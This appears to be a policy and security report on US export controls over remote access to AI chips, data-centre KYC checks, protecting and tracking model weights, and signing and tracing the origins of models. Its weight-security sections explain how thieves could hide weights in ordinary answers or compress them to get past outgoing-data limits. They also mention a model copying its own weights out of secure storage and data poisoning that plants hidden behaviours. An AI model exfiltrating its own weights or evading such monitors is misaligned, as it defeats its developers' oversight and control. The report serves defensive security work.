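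The operators know how their sites connect and how many chips each reseller has, but perhaps only the resellers know who the tenants are. Someone has to combine these records to find the right row of the table, and the rule gives that task first to the chip supplier.

### When a supplier counts as knowing

A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability of such use. Under the new rule, a supplier should also obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks have to cover whether people or companies in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

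If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, that is a "red flag", and the supplier is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppose a distributor asks an operator in Johor, Malaysia, who uses its chips, and the operator replies that its resellers' contracts are confidential. The distributor can apply for a licence, decline the sale or look for other evidence, such as a report from an auditor who has seen the resellers' files. If it ships the servers anyway, it can no longer defend itself by saying that nobody told it about a Chinese tenant.

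This removes the advantage of not asking, but it also makes a false answer more useful than an honest refusal. A complete-looking list of Singaporean tenants raises no red flag by itself, even if the operator made it up. The supplier has little reason to check the list, because it earns nothing if the sale falls through. To check it, the supplier would have to compare it with something the operator did not write, such as payment records or the resellers' own accounts.

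A supplier that ships without a licence must give the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day, the notice states that using the items to give covered companies more than 12 million TPP will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the items for that purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance. A recipient that signs for the notice will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the licence condition.

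The notice matters because the control still applies after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. An operator whose covered tenants already use 700 H100s therefore needs a licence before it rents 100 more to another covered company. It has to keep a running total by ultimate parent and check it before each new rental. A cloud service that lets customers add chips automatically would need to automate this check.

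Operators that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" here, although A&O Shearman think it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale note that the rule also does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the data centre will "face future export restrictions". This would hurt an operator that needs more US chips but may not worry one that already has enough.

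### Where the check can fail

**Hidden owners.** An ownership search on Megaspeed would have missed its loan from an Alibaba subsidiary. The new KYC duty asks about control as well as ownership, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be widening its idea of an ultimate parent to include control too. A lender with a claim on a company's whole business might count as having control, but an operator would have to ask about loans to find out about that claim.

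Bank records could provide an independent check on who owns a tenant, but US banks may soon collect less of this information. According to Bureaucracy Times, on the day the chip rule appeared, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency proposed that banks no longer verify the owners behind every new account by default, but decide when to do so based on risk. The change would not affect a bank in Singapore, but it could make American front companies harder to recognise.

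The supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. A month later, the operator may take on new tenants, or a Chinese company may buy an existing tenant without any change to the machines or accounts. From then on, enforcement relies mainly on the operator, which earns rent from the tenants it is supposed to turn away. The supplier could ask for an updated customer list before each new order, but it has much less influence over an operator that stops ordering.

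The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would help inspectors spot a data centre that has imported far more chips than it runs, but not identify which tenant is using the running chips.

An ownership check can miss a customer that trains a model for someone else. For example, a start-up with Singaporean owners could pass the check, rent 1,000 H100s, train a model to a Chinese client's specification and deliver the result. BIS's introduction to the rule addresses this case by extending the control to a customer that trains models for a covered company, takes part in the training or provides models to such a company.

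Such an arrangement is much harder to detect than to forbid. Confidential computing would hide the training from the operator, and even a full view of the machines would not reveal who was paying. That evidence is in the start-up's contracts and bank account. An operator could require large tenants to declare in writing whom they train models for, and could question a young company that rents more capacity than its known income would cover. After training, the client needs only a copy of the weights, and the same BIS rule removed the US control on exporting them. It is also uncertain whether a tenant that sells a Chinese company access to a model through an API counts as "providing" the model.

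**Data centres in the United States.** National Law Review points out that the new control does not cover computing capacity that a Chinese company rents in the United States, because the chips have not left the country. The control applies if an American cloud provider rents a Chinese company 1,000 H100s located in Johor, but not if the chips are in Virginia. US authorities can demand records directly from the operator in Virginia, but those records will be of little use if the operator never checked who its customer was.

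The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used a different approach for chips that it allows into China. Its licensing policy, revised in January 2026, requires the recipient of certain chips to have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The recipient can see who rents the chips, but BIS has fewer ways to inspect the recipient.

### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

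The main legal objection to the rule is that Congress may not have given BIS this power. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict cloud access to chips. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The bill has some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

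BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips. It has long had the power to ask what an exported item is for, and a supplier that ships servers to a data centre in order to serve a Chinese company is exporting them for a particular use. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule. This argument is convincing for a sale that has not happened yet, but less so for an operator that has owned its chips for two years and signs up a new tenant, because calling that a "transfer" treats a rental as if the chips had changed hands. The Remote Access Security Act would give that part of the rule a firmer legal basis.

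BIS's reading of the 2023 control is also arguably unfair. BIS maintains that the control always applied when a covered company was the main remote user, and it advises companies in violation to report themselves. A provider that relied on the earlier advice would have to report something it had reason to think lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments "contestable". The 2009 opinion and its 2014 confirmation predate the control, so BIS can argue that the control replaced them. But if renting through a third country had clearly been illegal since 2023, it is hard to see why BIS needed a new rule or a new law to stop the largest cases.

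### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would also have covered data centres in the United States. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one of which was President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

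A scheme of this kind would cover customers of every size, so its cost is a serious objection. A provider with a million foreign accounts, many of which spend a few dollars a month on a website, would have to collect a million sets of identity papers and protect them from theft. Few of those customers could train a large model with what they rent. A minimum size would remove most of the work. Providers could check only customers with access to, say, 100 or more advanced chips. Those customers' bills would run to thousands of dollars a day, so providers probably want to know who they are anyway to make sure they get paid. The minimum would have to apply to the combined total across linked accounts, or a customer could avoid the check by opening ten accounts with 99 chips each.

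Providers can also object to handing over their customer lists because, under the November 2026 rule, the list may go to a chip supplier that sells to the provider's competitors or rents out capacity itself. The rule requires sufficient information about the provider's checks, which may allow an independent auditor to examine the names and give the supplier only the total TPP and the number of covered companies. BIS would need access to the full file, since it could not tell from a total whether the auditor had missed an owner.

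Some customers may prefer a provider that asks fewer questions. The 2024 proposal would have applied to American providers and their resellers, so a customer who disliked the check could have moved to a foreign competitor with the same chips. The November 2026 rule applies to US-regulated chips in any country outside the United States, so it covers foreign providers that use them.

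## Storing and moving model weights

A tenant that has trained a model on rented servers can take it away as a file of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want that file because a frontier model costs far more to train than to run. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

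### Where the copies come from

A laboratory with one finished model has many copies of its weights. The training program saves a checkpoint every few hours so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. If a run lasts 90 days and saves every six hours, it produces 360 checkpoints, and the last few may be almost as good as the finished model. Later, if each server that runs the model for users needs its own copy, 500 servers hold 500 copies.

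| Copy | Purpose | Usual holder | How the record can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Resuming after a fault | Training team | The program saves it automatically and nobody deletes it |
| Backup | Recovering lost files | Storage team or a supplier | The backup software copies a whole disk, including the weights |
| Research copy | Experiments and further training | Individual researchers | Someone renames the file or converts it to another format |
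| Copy on an inference server | Answering users | Operations team | The server goes for repair with its disk still full |
| Copy at a partner's cloud | Serving the partner's customers | Cloud operator | The operator moves it or backs it up |
| Evaluator's copy | Outside testing | Testing organisation | The test ends and nobody asks for proof of deletion |

Research copies are probably the hardest to track because people make them by hand for many reasons. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. She expects laboratories to increasingly restrict them to data centres.

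Outside evaluators often don't need their own copy of a model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is a set of commitments that developers can sign. It says evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. A laboratory can provide this access on its own servers without handing over the weights. Under the Code, laboratories should also weigh the security risk of such access, because a thief could misuse the least restricted version most easily.

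### Keeping the inventory

The Code commits its signatories to keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models. They also have to control access to those devices and set up alerts for any copying of weights to devices they do not manage.

A useful registry entry for a copy of model weights gives the model and version, the file's hash and number format, the copy it came from, its location, the person responsible, which encryption key it needs, its purpose and a deletion date. (Proving which model a file contains, and what it was made from, is a separate problem.) When someone deletes the copy, the registry should mark the entry as closed but keep it, since an investigator may later need to know who had the model at a given time.

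The safest time to create an entry is before the copy exists. If the storage system releases a file only after writing the entry, nobody has to remember to do it. A laboratory that relies on researchers to register copies afterwards will miss some, most likely when they are busy.

The laboratory needs to check even an automatic registry against a second record, such as the storage system's access log or network traffic. It can also scan its machines for very large files. Suppose the registry lists 412 copies and a scan finds 415. Two of the extra files might be forgotten checkpoints and the third a converted copy on a researcher's computer. The scan covers only machines the laboratory manages, so it would miss a copy on a private laptop.

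An unrecorded copy of the weights is worse than a missing chip. A stock count will reveal the missing chip but not the extra copy. Someone who steals a chip gains only that chip's computing power, whereas someone with a copy of the weights has the whole model and can make more copies. Nobody will guard an unrecorded copy or delete it on schedule. RAND warns that weights can be stolen from a less secure extra copy even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive.

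The gap also misleads investigators after a leak. Identical copies have the same hash, so the hash can't identify which copy leaked, and investigators start with the list of people recorded as having one. If the real source is not on that list, they suspect people who are.

An inventory can track model weights because they are stored as a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which a registry of devices would not record.

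### A guarded transfer

In the hypothetical chain of custody, the laboratory puts a copy of its weights on the operator's servers. With a guarded transfer, it can send the encrypted file first and withhold the decryption key until it has verified the receiving machine's identity.

| Step | What happens | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypt | The laboratory records the file's hash, encrypts the file with a new key and sends it without the key | The laboratory's staff and its encryption software |
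| 2. Attest | The receiving machine signs a statement about its hardware and the code it has loaded | The chip maker, which vouches for the signing key |
| 3. Check | A verifier compares the statement with a list of approved hardware and code | Whoever runs the verifier and writes the list |
| 4. Release the key | A key service encrypts the file's key so that only this machine can open it | The key service's administrators |
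| 5. Log | Both parties sign an entry with the hash, the machine, the time and the approval | Whoever keeps the log, unless outsiders hold its latest hash |
| 6. Delete | The sender deletes the source copy if the agreement requires it | The sender |

The statement in step 2 must also include a new random number from the laboratory and a public key that the machine has created inside its protected memory. The random number prevents the reuse of old statements, as it does in the timing check. In step 4, the key service encrypts the file's key with the machine's public key. Without this encryption, another computer could pass along a healthy machine's statement and obtain the file's key.

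In step 3, a machine running an old program with a known flaw will pass if nobody has taken that program off the list. The person who edits the list should not also be able to release keys, because a dishonest employee with both powers could approve their own machine and send it the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

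Once it has the key, the machine decrypts the file and checks the hash. The EU Code calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security and for the keys to be stored in a dedicated security chip. Signatories should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power is off. A server sent out for repair then has no readable weights on its disk.

Deletion is the hardest step to prove, because a log entry for one deleted file does not rule out other copies. If every stored copy was encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. This does not work if somebody kept a copy of the key or saved a decrypted file.

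For the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues would make large transfers between protected sites on encrypted physical media and never send the file over a network. The laboratory could then track a sealed drive by its serial number, and the giver and receiver could sign for it as evidence clerks do for an exhibit. The file could still be copied in transit, so the decryption key should travel separately.

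### Weaknesses of confidential computing

Steps 2 to 4 rely on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep an operator from reading a tenant's memory. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider it ready for production use.

Commercial products have since developed, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, isolating the chip's memory and checking its code both depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose the weights even if the chip itself has no flaw. They also point out that the makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. This exclusion matters a great deal in a rented data centre, where the operator houses the servers and is one of the parties the laboratory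 wants to keep out.

Even on better hardware, attestation only identifies the code on a machine. Approved code can still have errors, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that operations that are harmless separately may leak data in combination. They see promise in a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the main processor, and in allowing only a small set of programs that someone has checked both singly and together. Restricting programs in this way needs no help from chip makers but may make the laboratory's own software more complicated.

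Buyers can test some of this themselves. The draft calls for buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that memory isolation holds, attestation is valid and the chips reject unsigned code. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them has to request them while the maker is still designing the chip.

### Serving the model from a partner's cloud

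An AI laboratory often lets a cloud company run its model for the cloud company's customers. The contract may say that the laboratory still owns the weights, but who can read them depends on where the decryption key is kept and how the servers protect their memory.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Who can read the weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Operator | Operator |
| Laboratory's key, ordinary servers | Laboratory, until it releases the key | Operator, once a server has decrypted the file |
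| Laboratory's key, confidential computing | Laboratory, until an attested machine receives it | Only the approved program, if the protection works |

The middle arrangement can give a false sense of security. The laboratory controls the key and can refuse to release it again, but the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, and the operator can usually read them while it does. Withholding the key also does not remove the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them. The contract should therefore set a deadline for each machine to attest again or erase its memory.

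The operator and the laboratory hold different evidence of a theft. The operator has the door records and network logs, while the laboratory has the record of key releases and knows what normal use looks like. If a server disappears, the operator may treat it as a lost $280,000 machine, although its memory or disk may have held a model worth far more.

The EU Code requires a developer that has signed it to send the authorities an initial report on a theft of weights within five days of learning that its model was involved, barring exceptional circumstances. If the developer's contract gives the operator three days to notify it, the authorities may hear of the theft eight days after the operator discovered it. The contract should set a much shorter deadline, cover suspected as well as confirmed theft, and require the operator to preserve its logs. The Code also requires signatories to keep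 their own incident records for at least five years.

The Code also covers a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, and lists isolated test environments as a defence. The inventory treats this like any other theft, because the registry would have no entry for the new copy, whoever made it.

### Limits on outgoing data

Encryption and attestation protect weights from anyone without the key. A thief who controls the machine running the model may get past both, because that machine holds the weights in readable form. Limiting outgoing data is a further defence because it slows the theft.

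The arithmetic is simple. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the connection lets out at most 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, then

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models' answers, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connections, whatever method they used. A limit on outgoing data therefore restricts how much can be stolen this way even if the theft goes undetected.

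It does slow down legitimate users too. An answer of about 500 words takes up roughly 3,000 bytes, so each limit allows a certain number of answers:

| Limit per second | Outgoing data per day | 500-word answers per day | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes | 864 gigabytes | 288 million | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte | 86 gigabytes | 29 million | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes | 8.6 gigabytes | 2.9 million | 116 days |
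| 10 kilobytes | 0.86 gigabytes | 288,000 | 3.2 years |

These figures assume that the thief can use the connection's full capacity. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out each day. At 300 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, 1 terabyte could leave in just over three days.

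RAND describes a heated debate among its experts about limits on how much data can leave a system that holds model weights. Some thought such limits incredibly useful and unlikely to affect lawful use much, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to lawful use. Both sides can be right about different systems. An internal research model that returns short reports can work under a tight limit, but a public service that sends images and video to millions of people cannot. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and call for other controls if it is not.

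A laboratory can reduce the data leaving the protected area by summarising results, removing the text in which the model reasons before answering, or compressing the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. But thieves can still compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this can reduce how long a limit on outgoing data delays them.

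Hardware should enforce the limit, because a thief who controls the servers could change a setting in their software. The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server has its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, 1 terabyte can leave in 100 seconds.

Even a well-designed limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, protect a research copy on a laptop elsewhere, or prevent someone from imitating the model by collecting its answers. It also does not alert anyone to a theft, so the thief gets the whole model unless somebody notices within the 11.6 days. A leak that takes years may matter less, since the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it.

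The thief can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, so the traffic stays below the limit and looks normal. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server check a sample of questions and answers. The server recalculates how likely the model was to produce each word, using the same starting value for the model's random choices. An answer with no hidden data should match the calculation closely, but not always exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A thief could still hide a little data within that margin.

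In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information that could be hidden to under 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model with about 1 terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. That figure is calculated rather than measured, and the largest model they tested is far smaller than 1 terabyte. Recalculating an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating one, which limits the extra computing needed, and the check also finds ordinary software faults. It would miss a model that gives away its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because recalculating the model's answers would produce the same answers.

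Tight bandwidth limits also slow the laboratory's own transfers. At 1 megabyte per second, sending a new 1-terabyte model to another site would take 11.6 days, and training one model across several sites could become infeasible. The laboratory therefore needs a second route for large transfers, such as the encrypted drives in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, and that route needs at least as much protection as the network.

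### RAND's five levels and what laboratories claim

People who discuss the security of weights mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report, for which it interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The levels describe which attackers a system can probably resist:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
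| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The measures RAND lists for SL4 include isolated storage for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing and four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely separate network for weights that are not in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

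The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people. A statement that a laboratory "meets SL4" can therefore mean only that the laboratory has installed the listed measures, without showing that they would stop the attackers.

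Outsiders have little evidence for placing a particular laboratory on the scale. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk says that laboratories do not publicly state their levels, and she offers only her own estimate. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that implementation of RAND's framework "remains incomplete", but they do not grade individual companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but say that being listed does not mean endorsing the draft. The list also does not show that either company has built what the draft describes. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to get there.

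The EU Code may not make these claims much easier to check. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks where necessary, and may leave out details that would weaken their security. They must arrange outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. Some secrecy is justified because a full description of the defences would help attackers. A laboratory could still let an independent team try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, and publish the result without the method. RAND's SL4 measures include tests of this kind, in which people and programs try to remove weights.

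Such a test would also have to specify the attacker. The Code describes an outside attacker without state backing as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A laboratory could truthfully report that it had kept out the first group and still lose its weights to the second.

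### Export control and theft

For almost two years, US export rules contained an unenforced control on model weights. BIS created it in January 2025 as ECCN 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed-weight models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a companion rule extended the control to certain weights produced abroad.

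Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the whole rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide how much risk to take because the text stayed in the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement counted as a rule. BIS ended the uncertainty with its rule of 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight confirms that the new rule removed both ECCN 4E091 and the companion rule.

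Nobody enforced the control, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. It would have given a laboratory a legal reason to record every copy it sent abroad. But a customs officer cannot see a file crossing a border, and the file does not show how many operations went into training it, so BIS would have depended on the laboratory's own records. The licence requirement would also not have stopped thieves, who would have ignored it.

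Some export rules still affect weights indirectly. The data-centre rule takes account of customers that provide models to Chinese companies, but the licence it requires is for chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model for a company in China or another embargoed country, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither measure replaces the general licence requirement for weights.

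Stealing model weights is illegal regardless of export rules. US federal law makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, and separate laws cover breaking into computers. For weights to count as a trade secret, their owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. A laboratory can more easily show a court what measures it took if it has an inventory of its copies and a log of key releases.

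## Checking which model was received

A firm that downloads a model cannot see the laboratory's inventory of copies. It has a folder of files, a name on a web page and perhaps its own security team's approval for one version. Someone may have altered a file, uploaded a different model under a similar name or left an outdated version in place.

### Verifying a signed model

A model usually arrives as several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, avoids this with its OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac,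 Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

The receiver's check has five steps:

1. Download the model and its signature file, which contains the manifest. Get the publisher's certificate, or the name of the account it signs with, from a separate source.
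2. Verify the signature on the manifest.
3. Confirm that the signer is the expected one.
4. Hash every file and compare the results with the manifest.
5. Compare the manifest with the version the firm approved.

Step 3 matters because anyone can sign a model. An impostor's signature on an altered model is mathematically valid, so the user tells the software which signer to expect. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives an IBM email address that identifies the expected signer of Granite models. The signer can prove control of such an address through Sigstore, a free signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore issues a certificate for the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log.

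Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and Nvidia's certificate from the company's NGC service. Someone who took control of that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A careful firm would obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

Step 5 detects whether the firm has received an older version of the model than the one it approved. If a publisher finds a flaw in version 2 and releases version 3, the signature on version 2 usually remains valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests computing a single root hash for the whole model. If the firm's approval includes the root hash of version 3, version 2 will fail the comparison even though its signature is genuine.

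Checking a model takes little time. A computer that hashes 1 gigabyte per second could check a 131-gigabyte Llama 3.1 model from Nvidia's catalogue in just over two minutes. CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory, because someone could replace a file on the disk in between. Publishers should also sign early. Nvidia signs just before publication, so its signature would not reveal a change that an insider made between training and signing.

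A model with a valid signature can still be dangerous. Some models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a user opens it. A receiver can refuse the format, as in one of CoSAI's examples. CoSAI wrongly claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a producer show that somebody else altered a model, but it also links the producer to any faulty model it signed.

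### Who signs models now

Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1 also shows a "signed" badge. Users verify that signature with Nvidia's certificate, so it confirms that the model is the one Nvidia released, but they have to rely on Nvidia that the model came from Meta. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint it puts on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In July 2026, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:37283* announced the general release of a signing and verification tool for companies that run their own signing service.

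Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has gone less far. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This saves the uploader work but requires everyone to trust the hub, which could sign an altered model in an uploader's name. The uploader could discover this from the public log, but would have to check it. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor is therefore true only if the distributor does not control the signing identity.

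These announcements show that signing works at a few large publishers, but they don't show what share of downloaded models are signed or how many users check the signatures. Hugging Face scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed passwords or keys, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). A scan may find a harmful file, but it cannot establish that a harmless-looking model came from the company named on the page.

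### A bill of materials for training

A signature on a finished model does not show how the model was made. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what went into the model, such as its datasets, base model, software and training settings. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The two main formats for software bills of materials now have fields for AI.

The value of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) depends on who writes it. Hugging Face models usually have a model card, a description that their creators write by hand. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can guarantee that these cards are complete or accurate. A tool that builds an AIBOM from a finished model's card would copy any false statement in the card.

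AIBoMGen has the training platform write the record instead. An engineer submits a dataset, a base model and the settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. A buyer can later give the platform the signed record and a model file to check whether they match.

Engineers cannot run their own code on the platform, because their code could falsify the record. This restriction makes the platform much less useful. The platform supports only certain tasks with tables and images, in one programming framework, so nobody could use it to train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back a larger version.

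Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The test did not vary the size of the files, so it does not show how long this would take for a large model. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 1-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes, still a small fraction of a training run that lasts weeks.

The main remaining threat is poisoned data. An attacker can submit a correctly formatted dataset containing examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, and the platform will train on it and sign an accurate record. If someone later discovers the poisoning, they can use the dataset's hash to find the other models trained on it. The platform also signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could produce convincing records for models the platform never trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in dedicated hardware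 and replacing it regularly.

### A registry from training to test score

AIBoMGen covers one training job and cannot yet link its record to the next. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has built a registry that links records from five stages, though on weaker evidence. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the institute adapted DeepSeek-V4 models to planning problems such as scheduling and transport. It trained them first on documents about the field and then on worked examples, converted the weights to a standard format, put the models on a server and tested them. At each stage, the software writes a manifest and stores one copy with the output and another in the central registry.

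| Link | How the registry makes it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage to second | The second stage loaded its weights from the location where the first saved them | Someone overwrites the files at that location |
| Second training stage to converted model | The conversion program records the training run and checkpoint | Someone replaces the weights but leaves the manifest |
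| Converted model to server | The launch program reads the manifest stored with the weights | The manifest no longer matches the weights |
| Server to test score | The tester supplies a reference to the server's manifest | The tester leaves it out |

The registry labels each link by its strength. An "exact manifest" link means that one stage read the manifest of the stage before, while a "path match" means that two records list the same location. If the evidence is insufficient, the label is "missing". These labels are less misleading than a plain tick, but even an exact manifest link does not prove that the weights are unchanged, because the registry as described uses names and locations without hashes or signatures. Including a hash of the weights in each manifest would mostly fix this.

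The strength of a link affects what a reader can conclude from a result. On one test, a smaller DeepSeek model scored 48.73% after the second training stage alone and 59.39% after both. The institute attributes the difference to the first stage, and the registry supports this with a match between file paths. The registry would not show whether anyone had overwritten the files at those paths, though nothing suggests that anyone did. The last link is optional, so a score can be recorded without being linked to any particular weights.

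### Altered models and their parents

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), merging two models and compression all change a model's hash. The new hash contains no reference to the old one, so hashes can link a new model to its parent only if someone records both hashes.

CoSAI wants anyone who alters a model to verify the parent model's signature first, then sign the new model with a record that names the parent. A receiver can then follow the signatures back to the original model. The method depends on every publisher in the chain cooperating, and CoSAI accepts that a receiver may be able to verify only part of a model's history if earlier publishers did not sign.

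This matters most when someone finds a fault in the parent. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 136 of them had served as the base for 419 fine-tuned models. Such a count probably misses any derivative whose maker never named its parent. The owners of derivatives also need to be warned, and some of their models may be more than one step removed from the parent. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models that have been altered at least twice.

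### Fingerprints and reconstructed lineage

Without a signed record, an investigator can examine the model itself for traces of its parent. Some methods compare features that survive ordinary fine-tuning, such as patterns in the weights or answers. Others look for a fingerprint that the developer planted beforehand, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question.

Comparing two models' weights can reliably show whether they share an origin. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The method requires both sets of weights, so it cannot be used on a model that a company offers only through an online service.

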